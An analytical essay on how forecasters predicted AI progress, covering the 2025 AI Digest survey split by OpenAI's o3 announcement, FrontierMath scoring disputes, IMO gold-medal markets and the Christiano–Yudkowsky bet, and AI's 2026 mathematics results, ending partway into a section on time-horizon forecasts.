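On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, almost three weeks into a seven-week survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. About a third of the respondents had already answered, and the rest could have seen o3's scores before answering. The announcement therefore created a natural experiment, dividing respondents into groups much as an experimenter would. The XPT showed less clearly how forecasters react to a breakthrough, because many of its participants had evidently not heard of Minerva when they first answered.

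### Who answered and what they forecast

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, created the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting research group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. Four asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models were in a particular area, such as cybersecurity. The last two were about the revenue of three AI companies and the share of Americans who would call technology the country's most important problem. Respondents could skip any question.

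The respondents mostly came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and they expected much more from AI than most people do. According to Epoch AI, half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most had worked on or studied AI, but usually for five years or less. The results therefore can't show how superforecasters or the public would have reacted to o3.

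| Benchmark | Record before o3 | Median forecast, all respondents | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a system scores 0 for leaving the starting code unchanged and 1 for matching an expert's reference solution. Scores are not percentages and can exceed 1.

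### FrontierMath before and after o3

FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3. Its problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The Fields Medalist Terence Tao thought that in the near term only a domain expert, or a semi-expert working with AI and algebra software, could solve them. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, against a previous best of about 2%. According to Goldman (2024), Sam Altman said the new models began the "next phase" of AI.

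o3's announced score on FrontierMath was already higher than the median early forecast for the end of 2025, a year away. Because a record score can't go down, that forecast was already too low, even though none of the five benchmark questions resolved that day, since they all asked about the end of 2025.

Epoch AI describes the median forecast before o3 as "around 30% below" the final result of 40.7% and the median after it as about 10% too high. These gaps must be in percentage points, which puts the early median at about 11% and the late median at about 51%. If they were percentages of the result, the early median would have been about 28%, but Binksmith and colleagues report that o3 exceeded the early median with a score they put at 24%.

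The median of all respondents, 40%, was almost exactly right only because the survey combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median would have been about 30 points too low if the survey had closed on 19 December, and about 10 points too high if it had opened on 21 December. Its accuracy depended on how many people happened to answer in each period, so it is no evidence that anyone understood how fast FrontierMath scores would rise.

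The two groups came from much the same audience, so differences between the people in them are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap in their medians. The comparison is imperfect, though. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* explains that the site saved answers as people went, with no final submission, so someone could have started before the announcement and finished after it. The organisers also didn't update the survey's reference scores until several weeks after launch, and some people who answered after 20 December may have relied on the old ones. Both problems would make the groups look more alike, so the true effect of knowing about o3 may have been even larger.

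Binksmith and colleagues found that forecasts made after the o3 announcement were generally more bullish on RE-Bench too, although OpenAI's headline results did not include that test. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* lists results on FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, an American mathematics competition and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, along with a programming contest rating. Respondents evidently took these results as news about AI in general, as a forecaster who believed in a strong common factor should have.

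### What counted as o3's score

The 24% that respondents saw after the announcement was AI Digest's estimate, not a measured score. The survey's rules capped a system's computing costs at what it would cost to pay a person to do the same work equally well. OpenAI's chart had bars at about 8% and 25%, but OpenAI had not said how much the computing for either result cost.

Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the questions, explained his estimate in the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet with play money. He guessed what o3 and a graduate student would each need to spend per problem to reach 8% and 25%, and then looked for the score at which the two costs were equal:

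| | Cost per problem at 8% | Cost per problem at 25% | Score at which o3 costs as much as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $200 | $1,000 | |
| o3, first guess | $20 | $10,000 | about 16% |
| o3, revised guess | $7 | $1,200 | about 24% |

The first guess was that o3 cost a tenth as much as a person at a score of 8% and ten times as much at 25%. On a logarithmic cost scale, the costs would be equal halfway between those scores, at about 16%. Lifland revised the guess after deciding that an Epoch AI employee had probably compared the total cost of two tests, not the cost per problem. Eric Neyman, who was trading in the market, thought the rules would give a score between 5% and 10%. The announcement could therefore have set a record of 8%, 16% or 24%, depending on how much OpenAI had spent, and 8% would not have passed the early median.

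AI Digest rejected the SWE-bench Verified score of 71.7%. According to Binksmith and colleagues, it counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed the hidden tests, and the survey allowed only one attempt. Extra attempts can raise a score a lot, since a model that fixes a bug in 40% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>). A working programmer can't see the hidden tests, so can't use them to pick out the right attempt.

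Under AI Digest's rule, the record rose to only 62% in December 2024 and reached 70% by May. But some respondents started from 72% and argued that scores that high tend to rise quickly. This may help explain why the median forecast of 88% was seven points too high. Other respondents started from 55%, which should have pulled the median down.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* presented the gap between this score and OpenAI's own as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks more. The scores differed partly because OpenAI and Epoch AI had tested different models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, wrote that OpenAI had confirmed that the public o3 was not the model it had previewed in December. OpenAI may also have let its version use more computing power, and Epoch AI used a later edition of the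 benchmark with 290 problems instead of 180. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 is now 18.7%.

OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the test's problems from Epoch AI and had the solutions to all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Forecasters in December therefore had good reason to treat the 25% score with some caution, though this doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. In hindsight, most of the jump was real, since 18.7% is still about nine times the earlier record and the best score more than doubled by the end of 2025.

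### Did forecasters overreact?

The late respondents expected FrontierMath scores to rise by another 27 points in 2025, from 24% to about 51%. Before o3, the median respondent had expected a rise of only about 9 points. The late respondents therefore started from a higher score and also expected three times as much further progress. Epoch AI describes this as a slight overreaction. Its analyst admits he made the same mistake in May 2025, when he expected the record to clearly exceed 50% and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast.

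Other forecasters predicted higher scores. Metaculus ran the same question, and when 15 people had answered, almost certainly after o3, their median was 65.7%. Their combined forecast gave a 75% chance of a score above 52%. Metaculus later showed an estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters. On Manifold, the highest range people could bet on ran from 30% to 100%. Traders put 89% on it, which made the ranges almost useless, so Manifold opened a new market with narrower ones. When a small Manifold market on RE-Bench, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, closed in February 2025, traders had put 59% on scores above 1.2. The result was 1.13. Few people took part in these markets, so they are weaker evidence than the survey.

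About half of the survey's overshoot could be due to the starting figure of 24%, which came from OpenAI's tests. The final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores. If late respondents had started from Epoch AI's 18.7% and added the same 27 points, their median would have been about 46%, five points too high.

Errors in the test may account for the rest. Epoch AI later found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath. If the same rate applied to the problems behind the 2025 result and no model could get credit on a faulty problem, the highest possible score was 57%. The best model would then have solved about 71% of the sound problems, and the median forecast of 51% would have required solving about 89% of them. In that case, many people who seemed to have overestimated AI had instead overestimated the quality of the test. Forecasters couldn't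 have known about the errors in January 2025.

The deadline also affected how accurate the forecasts looked. In October 2025, ten months after the announcement, the best single-run score Epoch AI had seen was still only 29%, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). If the question had closed then, the late median would have been 22 points too high, and the early median, from people who had never heard of o3, 18 points too high. The record then rose by almost 12 points in the last two and a half months of the year, which brought it much closer to the late median.

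After an earlier jump, Minerva's result on MATH, the Hypermind and Metaculus medians for the next MATH record were only about five points off, in opposite directions. These errors and the 10-point overshoot after o3 were far smaller than the errors before the jumps, which were about 49 points on MATH and 30 on FrontierMath. In both cases, forecasters were right to revise heavily after a single result, and two cases with errors in both directions don't establish a general tendency to overreact.

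### Early and late respondents on the leaderboard

AI Digest ranked 413 respondents by their scores across the survey. If knowing about o3 helped, people who answered late should be more common near the top. A rough test is possible without the full ranking, because AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of three staff members both overall and within their own group.

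Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall and 8th among the 275 people who answered after the o3 announcement, so the top ten included eight late respondents and two early ones. Thomas Larsen came 16th overall and 14th among the late respondents, so the same two were the only early respondents in the top 16. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall and 8th among the 138 early respondents, which puts eight early and 33 late respondents in the top 41.

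Early respondents made up 138/413 of the ranking, or 33.4%. Multiplying this share by the number of places gives the number of early respondents to expect if timing made no difference:

| Places | Late respondents | Early respondents | Early respondents expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 8 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 11–16 | 6 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 17–41 | 19 | 6 | 8.4 |
| All of the top 41 | 33 | 8 | 13.7 |

About 12% of the late respondents reached the top 41, compared with 6% of the early ones. If timing made no difference, two or fewer early respondents would land in the top 16 about 5.5% of the time, and eight or fewer would land in the top 41 about 3% of the time. These results aren't independent, since the top 41 includes the top 16, and the cut-offs are arbitrary because they depend on where three people happened to finish. Still, people who answered late seem to have had a moderate advantage.

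Neither the AI Futures Project nor Epoch AI mentions any adjustment to the scores for the date of each answer, and the shortage of early respondents near the top also suggests that there wasn't one. If AI Digest had compared people only with others who answered in the same period, each group should have had roughly its share of the top places. Without an adjustment, the ranking partly reflects the extra information that later respondents had rather than their skill.

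Late respondents may also have been better forecasters. In the survey's last week, Jonas_ asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to take part and pass the survey on to "AI public intellectuals or discourse influencers". Excitement over o3 could also have drawn in people who followed AI closely. Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th, and everyone from 11th to 16th place had answered late. If those ranks come from the same version of the leaderboard, he answered late too. Self-selection could also have favored the early group, since the people who answered first may have been the most committed. Three ranks aren't enough to separate these effects. Nor can they be used to compare the average respondent in each group, because a group whose forecasts vary more will have more people at both the top and the bottom.

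Ajeya Cotra, the best-known early respondent, registered her forecasts on 13 December, a week before the announcement, and came third. In the article setting out her 2026 forecasts, she wrote that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Knowing about o3 would have helped her on FrontierMath but might have pushed her other forecasts even further above the results. Kokotajlo's weakest question was RE-Bench, on which he too expected faster progress than occurred, so the news could have made that forecast worse as well. Not knowing about o3 was a handicap mainly on one question out of eleven, and a good forecaster could make up for it on the others.

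Asking the early respondents for new forecasts after 20 December would have been a better experiment. The change in each person's forecast would have measured the effect of o3 directly, with no need to assume that the two groups were alike.

### Intervals and views about the future

Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each numerical forecast, and about a third of those who answered did so.

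| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, almost exactly what it should be. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than 684 independent intervals would be, because everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome. If the FrontierMath question had closed at October's 29%, many intervals would have switched between hit and miss at once. The intervals amount to at most seven independent tests, and fewer if a shared factor affects the benchmarks.

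Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. On the five benchmarks, the group with shorter timelines had a mean score of −0.014 and the other group had 0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny, since individual scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. It was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39). If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

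That test treats respondents as independent, but their accuracy all depended on the same five results, so even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. People with short timelines had generally forecast higher scores, and results near the middle of everyone's forecasts didn't give them or people with longer timelines much advantage. The AI Futures Project notes that, since the benchmark forecasts were about right, one might "naively" conclude that AI is on track for the respondents' median date of 2030. That conclusion is weak because people who expected much later dates did just as well on the same questions.

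### The questions o3 did not settle

Two of the questions about danger resolved within months because of other OpenAI systems. Binksmith and colleagues report that Deep Research, a research assistant, reached OpenAI's "medium" level for cybersecurity. The smaller o3-mini, announced together with o3, reached the same level for autonomy, the ability to act and adapt without people. The median respondent had given these events probabilities of 60% and 65%, respectively.

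In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system these questions depended on and stopped rating persuasion, so AI Digest could not resolve the persuasion question. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to be unresolvable too, but Epoch AI later listed it as a yes. The median respondent had given it a 30% chance. Epoch AI explains that many people doubted a model could meaningfully help novices, and that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, seems to have done so. It adds that a study from the same year found that superforecasters and biology experts had also drastically underestimated such help.

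Counting this question raises the average Brier score of the median forecasts about danger from 0.14 to 0.26. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the forecasts do clearly better than that without the question and slightly worse with it.

The last two questions were about AI's effects on the wider world, and o3's test scores were little help in forecasting either. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The median respondent also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion.

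Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey's starting figure was outdated. The survey put the companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion a year, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, while Epoch AI estimates that it was about $6.4 billion by December. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the better figure would have given only $19.2 billion, far too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold. Cotra forecast about $17 billion, barely better than the median, and still came third.

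## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI system had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had been forecasting this event on several platforms since 2021, and two well-known AI researchers had publicly disagreed about it. Some of the forecasting questions resolved soon after the news, while others that sounded almost identical stayed open.

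### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

Olympiad contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Every problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and about 8% of contestants win gold.

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points on that year's Olympiad problems, one short of gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three problems in algebra and number theory, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People first had to translate the problems by hand into formal languages that a computer can check, and some solutions took up to three days. Forecasters learned from this that AI was close to a gold-medal score but far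 from meeting the time limit.

A year later, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini language model read the official problems and wrote proofs in natural language within the time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model solved five of the six problems for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs but did not check how the system had produced them.

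OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. Its statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), describes an experimental language model that solved the same five problems without tools or internet access. Three former medallists, rather than the official graders, marked each proof and had to agree on the score.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes Terence Tao's warning about such comparisons with students. A team that submits only the best of many attempts, or quietly withdraws after a bad one, can look much stronger than it is. Neither company published enough detail to rule this out, although the proofs were public and nobody seems to have found a serious error.

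The mix of problems also made gold easier to win in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the systems solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, so Epoch AI concluded that the gold mainly showed better reliability. In a typical year, with two hard problems, the same systems might have scored 28. That score would have missed gold in 2024 but won it in some other years, because the threshold tends to fall when the problems are harder.

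### One market over three and a half years

Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had a deadline of the end of 2025. Traders noted its price, which serves as the crowd's probability, in comments at several points between early 2022 and the result. The last column gives the Brier score (lower is better) of someone who made the same forecast on that date.

| Date | Price of "yes" | Brier score |
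|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Around the end of 2023 | 31% | 0.48 |
| Autumn 2024 | about 70% | 0.09 |
| Early 2025 | about 85% | 0.02 |
| July 2025, just before OpenAI's announcement | about 40% | 0.36 |
| July 2025, after it | 93% | 0.005 |

A forecast of 40% gets the same score in February 2022 as in July 2025, but the earlier forecast was much harder to make. In 2022 no AI had won an Olympiad medal, and a forecaster had to predict more than three years of research. In July 2025 a forecaster knew that AI had come within one point of gold a year earlier, and had to predict only one contest. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing people who forecast at about the same time.

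More information did not always make the market more accurate. In spring 2025, traders on Manifold discussed a study in which leading language models scored below 5% on the US national olympiad. Publicly available models later fell short of gold on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Such results probably contributed to the price roughly halving between early 2025 and July, but the systems that won gold were not public. Google DeepMind's chief executive said the company had held back its result on Friday, the day before OpenAI announced its own. Some people therefore probably knew the outcome while the market was still near 40%.

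Even people working on these systems had expected less. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, the doctoral adviser of Alexander Wei, who went on to lead OpenAI's effort, had him forecast the best MATH score for July 2025. Wei predicted 30%, believing everyone else was too optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he recalls thinking in his first week at OpenAI that gold in 2025 was "really unlikely".

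The market may also have overreacted to news. If a price is always well calibrated, its past changes don't predict its next one, so its squared changes add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting price. For a starting price of 40%, that average is 0.24. The squared changes in the table, including the final step to 100%, add up to 0.67, almost three times as much. But a well-calibrated market could produce a total this large up to 36% of the time, and the comments may have recorded the price mostly at its extremes, so this is only weak evidence of overreaction.

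Forecasts of the date moved even further. Mowshowitz quotes a list of the median predicted year for an AI gold medal, apparently from Metaculus:

| Forecast made in | Median year |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

The forecast changed most, by 14 years, in the twelve months that included Minerva's jump on MATH. The 2021 forecast was far too late, but the 2024 forecast was much easier to get right because by then the remaining uncertainty was mostly about the next few contests.

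### Christiano against Yudkowsky

The Manifold market grew out of a debate in November 2021 between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Christiano expects heavy investment and very fast economic growth before the most dangerous systems arrive. Yudkowsky thinks the most powerful AI could arrive without these happening first. He doubts, for example, that the world economy will double in any four-year period before then.

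Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question that would resolve soon and on which they disagreed, and settled on the Olympiad. Christiano (2022) set out both forecasts that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave 8% to an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no number for this.

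The gold medal produced a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who began with no preference between the two forecasts would become 67% confident in Yudkowsky's. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the observer would have been 52% confident in Christiano's forecast.

Both men thought gold was unlikely, so they should have expected to learn very little from the result. Evidence is often measured in bits, where one bit is a ratio of 2 to 1. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky would gain one bit 16% of the time and lose 0.13 bits the other 84%, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. At that rate, it would take almost 90 such independent bets to reach a ratio of 20 to 1.

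Even a ratio of 2 may be too high for judging the men's views about AI in general, because neither had thought about the Olympiad question for long. One commenter suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's credibility by only 1.05 if he won, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

In comments on Manifold shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano recalled that he had first thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach, but had raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He blamed a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the claim he disagreed with most. A question chosen this way is more likely than a random one to expose an unusual mistake, so Christiano's error here is weaker evidence about his other forecasts.

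Both men also did worse than the market, whose 40% in February 2022 was 2.5 times Yudkowsky's probability and 5 times Christiano's. Yudkowsky therefore lost to the market by more than he beat Christiano. The market price was not very reliable, since one trader had just pushed it down from 58% and still thought it too high. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT, the domain experts were about as doubtful as Christiano, and the superforecasters were more doubtful.

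The best argument that the medal supports Yudkowsky's wider view comes from Christiano's own post. He wrote in advance that gold would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to very powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. These are likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 2. He added that a loss would suggest that his forecasts were too narrow in general, which would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

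But Christiano also gave reasons to discount the result. He expects progress to be smooth in fields where many people are investing heavily, and few had invested in automated theorem proving by 2022, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. Christiano said he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

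The timing also favours Christiano's side. The gold came at the last eligible Olympiad, a year after a silver that was one point short of gold. A commenter on his post had said that a win in 2022 would be much stronger evidence than one in 2025. The medal is decent evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but weak evidence that progress comes in sudden leaps. He had accepted the first point before the contest, saying that public progress had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

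He was also wrong about how an AI would do it. He had expected that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover in a year with a low threshold. Instead, language models reached a high threshold in a year with unusually easy problems. But he had doubted that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, and neither system solved problem 6, a hard combinatorics problem.

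### Why similar questions resolved differently

The market in the table resolved yes after Christiano confirmed the result. Other questions about an AI gold medal had conditions that the two winning systems did not meet:

| Question | Important condition | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, gold by the end of 2025 | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges it | Resolved yes |
| Metaculus, open-source AI wins gold | The system is open source | Stayed open |
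| Manifold, public AI wins gold in 2025 | The public had access before the contest | The two companies' systems did not qualify |
| Polymarket, gold in 2025 | One of two outside competitions confirms it | "Yes" traded at 0.1 cents |

The demand for open release goes back to the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal to build a gold-medal AI. Publishing a system before the contest rules out any suspicion that it has seen the problems. Yudkowsky objected that this "foolish little real-world obstacle" could make a prediction fail even if the technology existed. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) has the same requirement. Its median barely changed after two gold-medal scores at the 2025 contest, moving from 21 June 2026 just before the contest to 15 August 2026 after it. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet on similar terms without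 the open-source condition, and the 2025 result met those terms.

If the yearly medians that Mowshowitz quotes come from this Metaculus question, they were forecasts of when an open-source system would win gold. In that case, the July 2024 median of 2026 was not a year too late, because no open-source system won gold in 2025.

Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows that the Polymarket question asked whether "any AI" would win a gold medal, but named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a contest for openly shared models, as the sources that would decide it. People had traded about $1 million on the question. Before the contest, a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that the probability was only 30% on real-money markets but 70% on Manifold. Another guessed correctly that the real-money questions concerned open-source AI.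 The markets were forecasting different events, so the gap didn't necessarily reflect a disagreement about AI progress.

Questions also differed on the type of proof and the time allowed. The Grand Challenge required formal proofs, which would have excluded both winning systems, but Christiano accepted formal or ordinary ones. He allowed no partial credit and required a system to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 fell one point short of gold. With that point they would still have failed under Christiano's rules, because they took days and would have had to solve a fifth problem completely.

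Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem picked problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it picked problem 3. Both conditions held in 2024, so solving problem 6 would not have counted as solving the "hardest" problem, even though only five students managed it.

Christiano said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, so OpenAI's announcement was enough to move the market to 93% two days before Google's official result. A question that required official grading could not have resolved on OpenAI's result.

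Traders argued longest about the deadline. Christiano's forecast covered systems built before each contest, while Yudkowsky had written about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". In early 2025, one trader on Manifold argued that a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Eric Neyman disagreed, and Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count. He later said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if systems could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Manifold had already cancelled a copy of the market for its cash-prize contest because the criteria were too loose.

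Even the question about public access had a difficult case. Epoch AI mentions a professor who claimed to have got a gold-medal score from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was public before the contest, by giving it elaborate instructions and no further training. The claim might count if the question concerns only the model, but not if it concerns the whole system, including the instructions, because the professor published those only after the Olympiad.

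## The mathematics results of 2026 and forecasts for that year

In 2026, AI systems began to solve mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, and by autumn they had passed many forecasts for the whole year. Forecasters in January already knew about the 2025 Olympiad gold medal, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes as the tipping point. But Olympiad problems have known answers, so the medal was weak evidence that AI could do research. Minerva and o3 were each a single model from one company, whereas the 2026 results came from several companies over most of a year, so it is less clear whether they amount to one surprise or many.

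### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The spring results were modest. In February, Epoch AI added a set of unsolved research problems to FrontierMath. According to Dahlgren's *AI for mathematics* (2026), models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all solved the same one by late March, a question about hypergraphs (networks in which one link can join more than two points). On Metaculus, 118 people forecast how many of these problems AI would have solved by 1 May. Together they gave about a 37% chance to two or more, and the question resolved as one or fewer.

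Progress then sped up. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade AI answers to ten problems in a test called First Proof. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that four AI systems together gave passing answers to seven of the problems. In July, several systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

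The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists two more disproofs in late July, including one of a 153-year-old conjecture. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra, its next major model. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost customers about $2,000 at its list prices.

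In the largest release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. One of OpenAI's papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the hypothesis itself.

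djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

### One change in the rate, or many surprises

Fewer than 32 solutions came in the 34 years up to 2025, which is less than one a year, so six months at that rate would have brought about half a solution. Getting 32 instead is overwhelming evidence that the rate changed, but a single change could explain them all. A forecaster who answered a separate question about each of 100 problems in January, giving each a 1% chance of being solved that year, would have been wrong at least 32 times because of a single belief, that AI was not ready for research.

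The results in OpenAI's October release were also linked more directly. One proof shows that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This proof depends on two other new results in the release, so an error in either would invalidate it too. Four other papers cite the weaker Riemann result. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer said he recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

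The companies' results were less independent than the number of companies suggests. Three companies' models had solved the same hypergraph problem by March, and several systems that missed the hardest Olympiad problem in 2025 got perfect scores a year later. If each company had needed its own lucky discovery, they would seldom have reached the same point within months of each other. The most likely explanation is that the companies were improving similar models by similar methods.

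A forecaster who had predicted the new rate of solutions exactly would still have struggled to say which problems would be solved first, so questions about named problems do test something separate. OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open problems from a public list of Erdős's questions and gave each of five AI models $300 to spend on every problem. GPT-6 Astra, the finished version of OpenAI's model, solved two of them (3%).

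The number of surprises in 2026 also depends on how often a forecaster updated. By August, anyone following the subject knew that AI could solve old open problems, but many mathematicians were stunned again in October. One of them, Tim Santens, had thought of the weaker Riemann result as "complete science fiction". Someone who updated every month, and so had fully absorbed the August news, might still count two or three surprises. Someone who made a forecast in January and never revised it might count not much more than one, because the later results mostly enlarged an error that already existed.

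### The 2026 survey and a corrected test

AI Digest repeated its forecasting survey for 2026, with answers due by 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project. The questions run until 31 December, so final scores are not yet available. Manifold traders have been betting on copies of several questions, and the market prices give some idea of what people expected.

One copy, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, concerns the hardest part of FrontierMath, on which the record in December 2025 was 18.8%. Traders gave these probabilities for the best score by the end of 2026:

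| Tier 4 score | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 16% | 12% |
| 50% to 70% | 49% | 45% |
| 70% to 80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80% to 90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

The median rose only from about 64% to 68%. But by mid-June, traders in a second market, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, put the chance of a score of at least 80% at 98.9%. The May prices in the table add up to only 16%.

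On 12 June, Epoch AI released a version of FrontierMath that corrected the faulty problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. The survey's rules accept an updated version of comparable difficulty, so forecasts made in January can be judged against a test released months later.

A stronger model may have caused part of the jump in prices between May and June, but correcting the faulty problems probably helped too, since they had held scores down.

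Better models clearly contributed too. Traders in the second market also bet on whether a score on the easier tiers, 1 to 3, would reach 80%. The probability was at most 72% in February and 86% in April, before the correction, and 99% in mid-June. Still, correcting the answers changed the outlook for every open FrontierMath question at once, which gave forecasters a shared surprise unrelated to AI progress.

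### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April, came close to resolving another set of forecasts while people were still making them. The forecasts concerned the time horizon, a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need.

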